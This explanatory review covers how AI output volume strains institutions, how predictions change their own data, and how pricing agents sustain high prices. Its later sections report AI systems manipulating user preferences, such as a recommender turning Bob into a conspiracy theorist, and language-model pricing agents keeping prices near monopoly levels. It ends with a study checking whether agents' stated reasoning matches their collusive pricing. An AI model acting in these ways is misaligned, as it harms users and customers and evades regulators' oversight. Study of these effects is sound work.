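How much harm extra volume does depends on how close the receiver already was to its limit. Suppose a software team can check ten bug reports a day on average. Reports arrive at random, and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check, in working days, is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

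| Reports per day | Share of capacity | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

For a team that can handle ten reports a day, going from 9 reports a day to 9.9 is an increase of only 10%, but it makes the wait ten times as long because reports sometimes arrive in bunches. A team that is busy half the time clears a bunch in its next quiet hour. A team that is busy 99% of the time has almost no quiet hours, so the next bunch tends to arrive before it has dealt with the last one. If more than ten reports arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing. With 12 a day, it grows by two every day, and after 100 working days a new report has to wait 20 days.

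Overload leads to worse choices instead of longer waits when an institution can't let a queue build up, or doesn't have to. A conference must choose its papers by a fixed date, so its reviewers read each one less carefully. An employer with too many applications can stop reading them.

### When a good letter stops being a signal

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence developed the idea that an action that takes time or money can reveal something about the person who takes it. Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's chance of getting a $400 job by 5 percentage points, which makes the letter worth $20. A good worker quickly sees what the job needs and can write the letter in $10 worth of time, while a weaker worker needs $30 worth. Only the good worker writes one, so employers can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for both, both send one and employers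 can no longer use the letter to tell them apart.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before AI writing tools became common, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a coding applicant as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

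Galdin and Silbert then used the older data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Better workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had little except price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off, because they paid less for weaker workers.

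The simulation may overstate the harm, because employers in it can't look for new ways to judge applicants. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same site responded. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meanwhile, the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

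Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. The overall harm therefore looks small so far, but who gets hired could have changed without affecting these figures. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other facts visible on the site account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on these facts also favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

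Freelancer.com limits how many bids each person can make in a month, so although it is useful for studying the loss of a signal, it is a poor place to study a flood of applications. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described hiring without such a limit. They said people used to look at a job, decide they weren't eligible and not apply, but AI tools let them skip that step. In response, recruiters adopted AI and relied more on gut feeling to weed out applications that seemed artificial.

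Employers can also send out too many job posts. In an experiment by Wiles and Horton, described in City Journal, employers with an AI writing tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time on the description. The posts were more generic and contained less information for job seekers. Cui and colleagues note that the extra posts did not lead to more matches.

### The STOC conference

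The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee introduced the rules, but the public list STOC posted in November 2026 still showed 1,665 papers. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, the average member would read about 50, compared with about 24 if there were 800 submissions.

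Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two conferences in the same field, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. These totals don't separate good papers from bad ones, and some of the growth may be real progress. The STOC committee accepts that AI helps people solve important open problems. It worries that they can now do so without understanding the problem or the solution, whereas a correct proof used to be good evidence that its author could explain it.

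The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make both the papers and their authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work on camera. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final number of papers may be lower than 1,665. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

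The cap restrains prolific authors but does nothing about a thousand newcomers with one paper each. The video requirement affects everyone and restores some of the effort that AI removed. It also disadvantages good mathematicians who are bad speakers or aren't fluent in English, although authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception. Publishing names makes people answerable for their work, but reviewers may then give well-known authors the benefit of the doubt.

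### Can safe systems overwhelm a government?

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could damage public institutions even if every AI system were aligned with its users' intentions and values. Writing to an agency takes time, which limits comments, appeals and records requests to a number its staff can read. AI lets one person produce many different, plausible submissions with almost no effort, and the agency often has a legal duty to process them all. As submissions crowd each other out, each person's best response is to send more, which makes the crowding worse for everyone.

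Overwhelmed agencies would then put up what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "flood gates", such as complicated forms or paid priority. These reduce the number of submissions, but favour people with the money and experience to get past them. At the extreme, an agency might seek to suspend its duty to respond. No test of a single AI system would detect the problem, because each submission is harmless on its own. The researchers therefore recommend testing public channels under heavy load, as engineers test a bridge or a website.

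One of their examples is a citizen who uses AI to generate thousands of "quasi-legitimate" comments. If that citizen pretends to be thousands of people, this is misuse rather than second-order harm. The argument is more interesting when thousands of people each send one sincere comment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main real-world example of an overloaded office did not require AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded election offices with records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Großmann notes that the argument also applies to legal filings, but neither work gives figures for courts.

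There is more data on public comments about proposed US regulations. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the government's main site for them.

| Period | Average comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1,520,000 |

Most of this growth can't be due to generative AI, because it began long before the technology existed. Some of the early increase came from agencies gradually joining Regulations.gov, and a few controversial proposals attract most of the comments. The totals that journalists quote can also be badly wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to its count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes one proposal that received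 about 164,000 comments, though the press reported 500,000.

Cohn (2026), in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules*, reports a more direct case, in which the IRS and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them AI-generated. The next step is to measure whether those rules took longer to finalize, or whether officials missed more of the useful comments.

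An important protection for agencies is that the law directs them to consider the arguments people make, not how many people make them, so 10,000 comments with the same point need only one answer. But agencies still have to sort the comments to find the distinct arguments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on internet regulation, many of them copies of form letters. Software can easily group letters that share most of their words, but AI can write a different version for each sender. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise, which would deal with rewording and might make rulemaking faster.

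The sorting could miss an unusual comment that matters. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42.3 million comments, found that about 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency had added to a rule, 26% contained wording that the agency adopted directly, compared with 11% for provisions that it had modified.

Spangher and colleagues also asked AI models to comment on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30% of what the models wrote matched points that people had made. The models' comments were less specific than people's, cited less evidence and tended to agree with the government much more than with labour unions. People who tell an AI system exactly what they want to say may avoid this, but if many let it choose their arguments, agencies will learn less from the comments despite having more of them to read.

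### Caps, fees and identity checks

The effort that submissions used to require was never a fair filter, because it also stopped people with a good case but little time or writing skill. On Freelancer.com, workers whose letters had been the least tailored gained the most from the AI tool. Some of the extra submissions therefore come from people institutions should have been hearing from all along, and any new limit risks shutting them out again.

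A cap is simple, but it hurts people who have a good reason to exceed it, such as someone who has been out of work for months. A small fee mainly deters people who send a lot. At $2 each, 10 applications cost $20 and 500 cost $1,000. But $20 may matter more to an unemployed person than $1,000 does to a company, and many people would object to paying to comment on a law. Freelancer.com combines a cap with a fee. Free members can make 6 bids a month, while those who pay $8.95 can make 100 and also get the AI letter writer.

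Caps and fees work badly if one person can pose as many, so institutions may need to check identities. These checks exclude people without the right documents and deter those afraid to give their names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want systems that confirm a sender is a real person without invading their privacy, but even a perfect one wouldn't stop a flood from a million real people.

Another option is to limit how many applications a person can mark as a priority, without limiting how many they can send. The recruiting software company Greenhouse lets applicants mark one application a month as their dream job, and employers have been five times more likely to hire applicants who used the mark. Applicants probably use it on jobs that suit them, so the mark itself may have a smaller effect. Still, the mark is free, and newcomers get as many as everyone else.

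Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, offer another way to protect newcomers. In their model, applicants differ in how well they can polish what they say about themselves. As those differences grow, the best hiring rule comes closer to relying only on qualifications and work history. Qian and Yu propose accepting applicants with strong records directly and letting some of those the rule would otherwise exclude make their case in words.

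### Does AI screening invite more submissions?

Institutions can also use AI to read AI-assisted submissions. If this doubles the bug team's capacity to 20 reports a day, and reports stay at 9 a day, the average wait falls from one eight-hour working day to about 44 minutes. But if reports rise to 19 a day, the wait returns to one day. This is Tenner's recongesting effect, in which new capacity fills up.

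Whether that happens depends on why people were holding back. If long waits put them off, a faster service will attract more of them. If they expected to be rejected, the effect depends on whether the screening makes a weak submission more or less likely to succeed. At AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, every submission for 2027 gets an AI review that checks factual correctness. If the check is reliable, authors gain nothing by sending in a wrong paper, though they could still send in a correct but trivial one.

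Hiring software may lead people to apply for more jobs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a bias towards AI-written text in AI systems that screen résumés. That would push even reluctant applicants to use AI, which would make it easier for them to submit more applications. Changing the screening system's instructions or taking a majority vote among several models substantially reduces the bias.

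Filters that try to detect and reject AI-written text also block some legitimate comments. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 mass-produced comments and 2,000 from people with something to say, and its filter blocks 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. Staff then have 2,400 comments to read instead of 7,000, but 100 people go unheard. They may well be people who used AI because they struggle to write in English. Loosening the filter would block fewer of them but let through more mass-produced comments.

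## AI predictions that change what they predict

Once an agency blocks AI-written comments, people who want their comments to get through will learn what triggers the filter and write differently. This creates a feedback loop in which the filter changes the comments it receives next, so they no longer resemble the ones the agency used to train it.

A prediction can help make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also defeat itself. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes German job centres that are more likely to offer people training when a model predicts they will stay unemployed for a long time. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner and the model looks wrong. Perdomo and colleagues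 call both kinds of prediction performative.

### When retraining works

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Suppose a lender to people with poor credit divides its borrowers into a riskier group and a safer group of equal size. When everyone paid the same interest rate, 65% of the riskier group and 35% of the safer group defaulted. The lender now sets interest rates by predicted risk. For each percentage point that its prediction for the riskier group is above 50%, that group's default rate rises by a quarter of a point. The safer group's default rate falls by a quarter of a point for each point that its prediction is below 50%.

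| Model | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| After one retraining | 68.75% | 69.7% | 0.211 |
| After many retrainings | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Smallest possible error | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

Retraining settles at 70%, where the prediction is correct and more retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But the lender could make smaller errors on average by predicting 80%. That overstates the risk, but it also pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this "performatively optimal" model, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on them. "Optimal" here means only that the lender's errors are as small as possible, and the riskier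 borrowers are worse off under this model than under the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining will settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε is how far the data shift when the model changes slightly.
- γ is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best fit. If γ is large, the data leave little doubt about which model fits best.
- β is how quickly the slope of that error changes when the model or the data change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull the model a long way.

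Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this number is below 1. In the lender's case, it shrinks to a quarter each time, from 5 points to 1.25 and then to about 0.3. If the number is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A job centre's predictions could easily change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the centre offers job training to everyone whose predicted risk of long-term unemployment is above 50%, and that one group's risk is 60% without the training and 30% with it. The first model predicts 60%, so the group gets the training and only 30% become long-term unemployed. The next model learns from those results and predicts 30%, so the group no longer gets the training. Its risk goes back to 60%, and the cycle repeats for as long as the centre keeps updating the model with new results.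 The centre can avoid this by recording who got the training and predicting each person's risk without it.

A model that stops changing when it is retrained may still perform badly. Stable models are close to optimal when the data change little in response to predictions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable model has the largest error of any model. Developers can't tell which case applies from the stability alone. Knowing about the feedback before deployment would help. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that there has been little work on this, and proposes randomised tests while developers are still collecting data.

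### Two police districts and an urn

A model can also distort its data when its predictions determine where the data is collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents a police force's crime records as an urn, with a red ball for each crime in district A and a black ball for each crime in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

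Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime, so B should get 52.4% of them (11/21). In their model of predictive policing, B's share instead tends towards 100%.

If the urn keeps every ball and the split starts even, B's records would typically have to grow about 31 billion times over before B got 90% of patrols. But patrols can become this uneven much faster if the force relies on recent records. The table assumes 1,000 patrols a month, divided according to the previous month's records alone.

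| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

Every recorded crime is real, and the second month's split is exactly right. But from the third month on, the model treats all of B's extra records as evidence of more crime, although some of them come from the extra patrols. By the fifth year, district A has almost no police, even though it has almost as much crime as B.

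The model in the table is nearly perfect at predicting where crimes will be recorded, but it fails to predict where they happen. Whether it has met its specification depends on which of these the police asked for. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol, a commercial policing system, in effect predicts where crimes will be recorded.

The force can correct for this by discarding more records from places that get more patrols. In month 13, B gets 76% of patrols, so the force discards 76% of B's records and 24% of A's. That leaves about 20 crimes in B and 18 in A, which puts B's share back at 52.4%. Giving records less weight where there are more patrols would have the same effect without discarding any.

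Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, starting with 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model ended up sending it almost all of them. With the correction, its share settled near the right level. Including crimes that residents report also helps, because those reports don't depend on where the police go. If they count as much as crimes the police discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, an error of about three points. However, this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

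The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, B's records should rise more slowly as patrols increase, which would weaken the loop. The simulations show that the loop is possible, but measuring its strength would require data from a real police force.

### A measured loop in house prices

The best field measurements of a complete loop come from Zillow, an American property website that publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for each home. Sellers see the estimate when they set a price, and the algorithm then learns from that price. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, using three 2019 updates to the algorithm that abruptly changed the estimates for homes that had not themselves changed.

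When a home's estimate was 1% higher before listing, the seller asked for 0.73% more. When it was 1% higher after listing, the home sold for 0.08% more than others with the same asking price. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimate that raising a home's Zestimate, Zillow's estimate of its value, by $10,000 adds about $1,500 to the sale price. They also found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more.

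If their figure of $2,000 is right, a $10,000 overestimate of one home's value would add $1,500 to that home's price, $300 to each of 25 other homes' estimates, and $45 to the price of any of those homes that then sold. The error shrinks quickly as it spreads. Fu and colleagues found the same in simulations, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They then looked at neighbourhoods where prices had moved unusually far up or down when the US declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, and found that the gaps disappeared within months.

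Malik and Manzoor worry more about the algorithm's confidence than about individual errors. Zillow checks its estimates against sale prices, but if buyers and sellers follow the estimates, even a bad one will look accurate. Zillow then publishes a narrower range around it, people rely on it more, and it looks even more accurate. In Malik and Manzoor's model, this can continue until prices have nothing to do with what buyers would otherwise have paid. Their data support the model's assumptions but don't confirm this result. In June 2021, Zillow widened its ranges even though its average error had fallen, which suggests that the old ranges may have been too narrow.

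These results are reassuring about house prices, but they don't carry over easily to policing. Home sellers also hear from agents and see what buyers offer, which helps correct a bad estimate. A model trained only on data from patrols has no information about places the police don't patrol.

### Good directions and worse traffic

A navigation app can give every driver good advice and still make traffic worse. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city each morning. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and at first only 300 local drivers know about it.

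| Drivers on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Time on the motorway | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, before the app | 16 minutes | 30 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| 500 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1,000, with the app | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The app shows each driver which road is faster, and the shortcut is faster until all 1,000 drivers are on it. The first 200 drivers it diverts lower the average travel time slightly, but the other 500 raise it well above where it started. The app's final prediction of 30 minutes on either road is exactly right, but local drivers lose 14 minutes each, nobody else saves any time, and people who live along the shortcut get more than three times the traffic.

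To get the lowest average travel time, the app would have to send half the drivers the slow way. Those drivers could save up to ten minutes by switching to a rival app, so no company has much reason to try this alone. A toll on the shortcut would discourage drivers from taking it, whichever app they used.

*Performative Learning Theory* treats route planning as a standard case of performative prediction, and measures the reaction by the share of sampled drivers who change their route because of the predictions. That share is 70% in the example, but it doesn't measure whether the changes helped. To find out, a city would need to compare total travel times with and without the app. The app could well shorten them, because real apps also steer drivers around accidents and closed roads.

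### People who game a known rule

Loan applicants have a reason to change what a model predicts about them, for instance by closing some credit lines before they apply. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, so their condition under which retraining is guaranteed to settle also applies to lenders whose applicants game the model.

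Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a different approach with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a phone app like those that lenders use to set credit limits based on customers' phone habits. They first paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each one was to change. Outgoing texts were easier to increase than incoming calls. They then trained a model that relied less on easily faked habits, and offered people money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

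*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the later version of the study, reports that when participants knew how each model worked, the standard model's performance fell by 23% and the adjusted model's by 9.3%. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The experiment also openly invited people to game the model for small rewards. Borrowers with more at stake might try harder to game it, or might hold back for fear of losing future loans.

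People can game a decision rule even when it involves no machine learning. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a welfare programme, and the resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Keeping a rule secret makes gaming harder, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding out why they were rejected. Some responses to a rule are desirable. If a lender rewards paying bills on time, applicants who start doing so may become safer borrowers.

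### AI that changes what people want

Recommender systems and AI assistants can also change the preferences by which people judge them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, so he rates each later one +100. By the third, the total is positive. An AI system trained to maximise Bob's ratings over time would therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

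Optimizing only for Bob's next rating, the obvious remedy, would lead the system to choose clickbait, which gets a good rating now but loses his trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count and find a drawback in each.

| What the AI system tries to satisfy | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
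| Their preferences at the end | It can ignore everything they objected to earlier |
| Their preferences at the start | It can stop them from changing their minds, or make their later selves miserable |
| The preferences they would have had without AI | It gives up on helping them to improve those preferences |
| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how these develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
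| Their next reaction only | It still chooses clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they might have, each at least as well as doing nothing would | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last option uses inaction as its baseline, as do some impact measures (methods for limiting an AI system's side effects). It would rule out converting Bob, since his original self objects. But it would also rule out teaching a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics, if the pupil's original self would rather have been left alone.

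If a developer wanted to serve Bob's original preferences, a system that turns him into a conspiracy theorist has a misspecified goal, as did the email assistant that made its users anxious. But "give users what they want" doesn't specify which preferences count, so a developer could follow that instruction faithfully and still produce the same result. Großmann calls the society-wide version of this problem "performative target shift". People who use AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it act on its own, and then judge later systems by that looser standard.

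Carroll and colleagues' cases are thought experiments. Fu and colleagues review field evidence on recommender systems and the results are mixed. One study found that Facebook's algorithm may show people less news that challenges their views. Another found that political polarisation in the US had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. On a music streaming service, personal recommendations may have narrowed what each person listened to while making listeners more different from one another. Most of this research measures what people see or choose, which can change even if their preferences stay the same. A better test would randomly assign people to use a recommender system or not, then compare what they choose months later, when neither group has recommendations.

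## Pricing agents that keep prices high without being told to

Pricing software can change the behavior of the rival software it learns from, much as a recommender system can change the people whose choices it learns from. When two competing shops let programs set their prices, each program responds to the other, and customers may end up paying more even though neither owner asked for that. This interaction effect arises between competitors rather than between agents cooperating on a task, and researchers have measured it better than any other interaction effect.

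### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose shops A and B sell similar headphones, which cost them $10 a pair. Each week a shop sells

pairs sold = 70 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price

The competitive price, here $30, is the one at which neither shop can earn more by changing its own price alone. At that price, each shop sells 40 pairs and makes $800 a week. The monopoly price, here $40, is what a single owner of both shops would charge. At that price, each shop sells only 30 pairs a week but makes $900. The table shows shop A's weekly profit.

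| | B charges $40 | B charges $30 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $40 | $900 | $600 |
| A charges $30 | $1,000 | $800 |

In any one week, A makes more at $30 whatever B does, but B can respond the next week. If A cuts its price to $30 and B follows, A earns $100 more in the first week than it would have without the cut, then $100 less in every week that both stay at $30. One such week cancels the gain, and a second leaves A worse off overall.

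A also has to care about later weeks. Let δ be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to A today. If B would respond by charging $30 for ever, cutting doesn't pay when

δ ≥ (1,000 − 900) / (1,000 − 800) = 0.5

A program can learn all this by trial and error. It starts by trying prices at random and keeps an estimate of what each price will earn in the long run, given what both shops charged last week. When B has just charged $30 and will probably do so again, A's program earns $800 by matching B and $600 by staying at $40, so it learns to answer a low price with a low price. For B's program, a cut from $40 then earns $1,000 in the first week and $800 in each week of low prices that follows. If δ is 0.95, staying at $40 is worth $18,000, while a cut followed by two weeks of low prices is worth $17,915. B's program therefore learns not to cut its price, and A's program learns this in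 the same way.

### Q-learning agents

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs really do learn this. They used Q-learning, a simple method that updates its estimates after every period:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight the program gives to its latest experience. Two such agents competed in a simulated market where the product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. Each agent had 15 prices to choose from and a memory of only the previous period. Neither started with any information about the market, and they could not communicate.

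Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A headphone shop that made $870 a week would have a profit gain of 70%. The agents ended with gains of 70 to 90%, depending on their settings.

The evidence suggests that retaliation kept prices high, and that the agents had not simply failed to discover undercutting. The researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its own price by about 13%. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Agents with no memory, which cannot retaliate, priced almost competitively. So did agents that gave little weight to future profits, with a profit gain of 16% when δ was 0.35.

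The main weakness is how slowly these agents learn. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, about eight years if prices change every five minutes, though profits began to rise well before that. A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the training doesn't transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

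Q-learning may also be unusual. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller got every sale. One algorithm, UCB, often kept prices high. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 reached competitive prices.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

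Language models need no such training because their pretraining text already covers prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The plain-language instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention retaliation, price wars or that the competitor was a computer.

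The researchers compared two prompts over 21 runs each. One included the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Some sellers charged more than the monopoly price.

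When asked, the agents with the first prompt also answered that lower prices increase sales. The second prompt seems to have changed the agents' focus without giving them new information. A shop owner could easily write either prompt without considering what rivals would do, and the shop earns less with the prompt that is better for customers.

Fish and colleagues tested whether worries about price wars were keeping prices up by rewinding the runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but a single sentence explains only a small part of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

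The agents retaliated weakly. When a rival's price was lower by 1, agents with the first prompt charged about 0.10 less in the next period, and those with the second charged about 0.02 less. The Q-learning agents responded far more strongly. It is therefore unclear how much of the language models' high pricing depends on punishment and how much results from agents finding an acceptable price and no longer looking for a better one.

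Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and again found prices above the competitive level.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' pricing patterns. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for instance in how well they are managed, the researchers used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

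An earlier version of the study by Assad reports that adopting the pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it, and rose by 28% when both did. A later version, quoted by Harrington (2024), found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

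This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station learn what its customers will pay, because stations with no competitors and lone adopters should then have benefited too. But the researchers had to infer which stations even used the software, so they couldn't check whether it was retaliating against price cuts. Harrington notes that many German stations bought their software from the same supplier, a2i Systems, and a shared design might raise prices without either station's software learning anything about the other.

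The margin is also a small part of the price. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% rise in its margin costs the driver about 2 cents more a litre.

### When the agents differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers used the same kind of agent with the same goal, but real competitors may use different agents or give them different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

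| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for short-sighted agents matches the headphone example, because a seller with a low δ has little to fear from a price war. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. The figure for three agents seems odd, because more sellers should make high prices harder to sustain. Part of the explanation may be that the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the same price looks higher by comparison.

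Using models from different companies is not enough to bring prices down. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with cheap models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
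| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

On average, the mixed markets had slightly lower profit gains than the markets with one model, but the difference was not significant. Some mixtures seemed to raise the gain and others to lower it, though none of these effects remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The differences between single models were much clearer.

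Lee's result conflicts less with that of Keppo and colleagues than it seems to, because Keppo's sellers had different goals or different information, whereas Lee's had the same instructions and saw the same prices. A town where every shop uses a different company's model could still have high prices if the models all plan equally far ahead and can see each other's prices.

Lee also found that once prices had settled, after the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini agents retaliated against a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. Yet a seller that cut from the monopoly price to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others kept their prices unchanged. High prices like these depend on no seller trying very hard to undercut them, and a more aggressive competitor might bring them down. Calvano and colleagues would not call this collusion,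 since economists usually reserve the word for cases where rewards and punishments keep prices high, but customers pay the same whether or not it counts as collusion.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they received the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. When the models instead received a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices, with probabilities, to use over the next 25 periods, competition pushed prices down.

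### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and regulators might be able to use that reasoning to catch agents that keep prices high. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models by comparing what each agent said it was responding to with what its prices actually followed, and scored the match from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models in markets with two sellers.

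| Model | Profit gain | Match between reasoning and prices |
|---|---|---|
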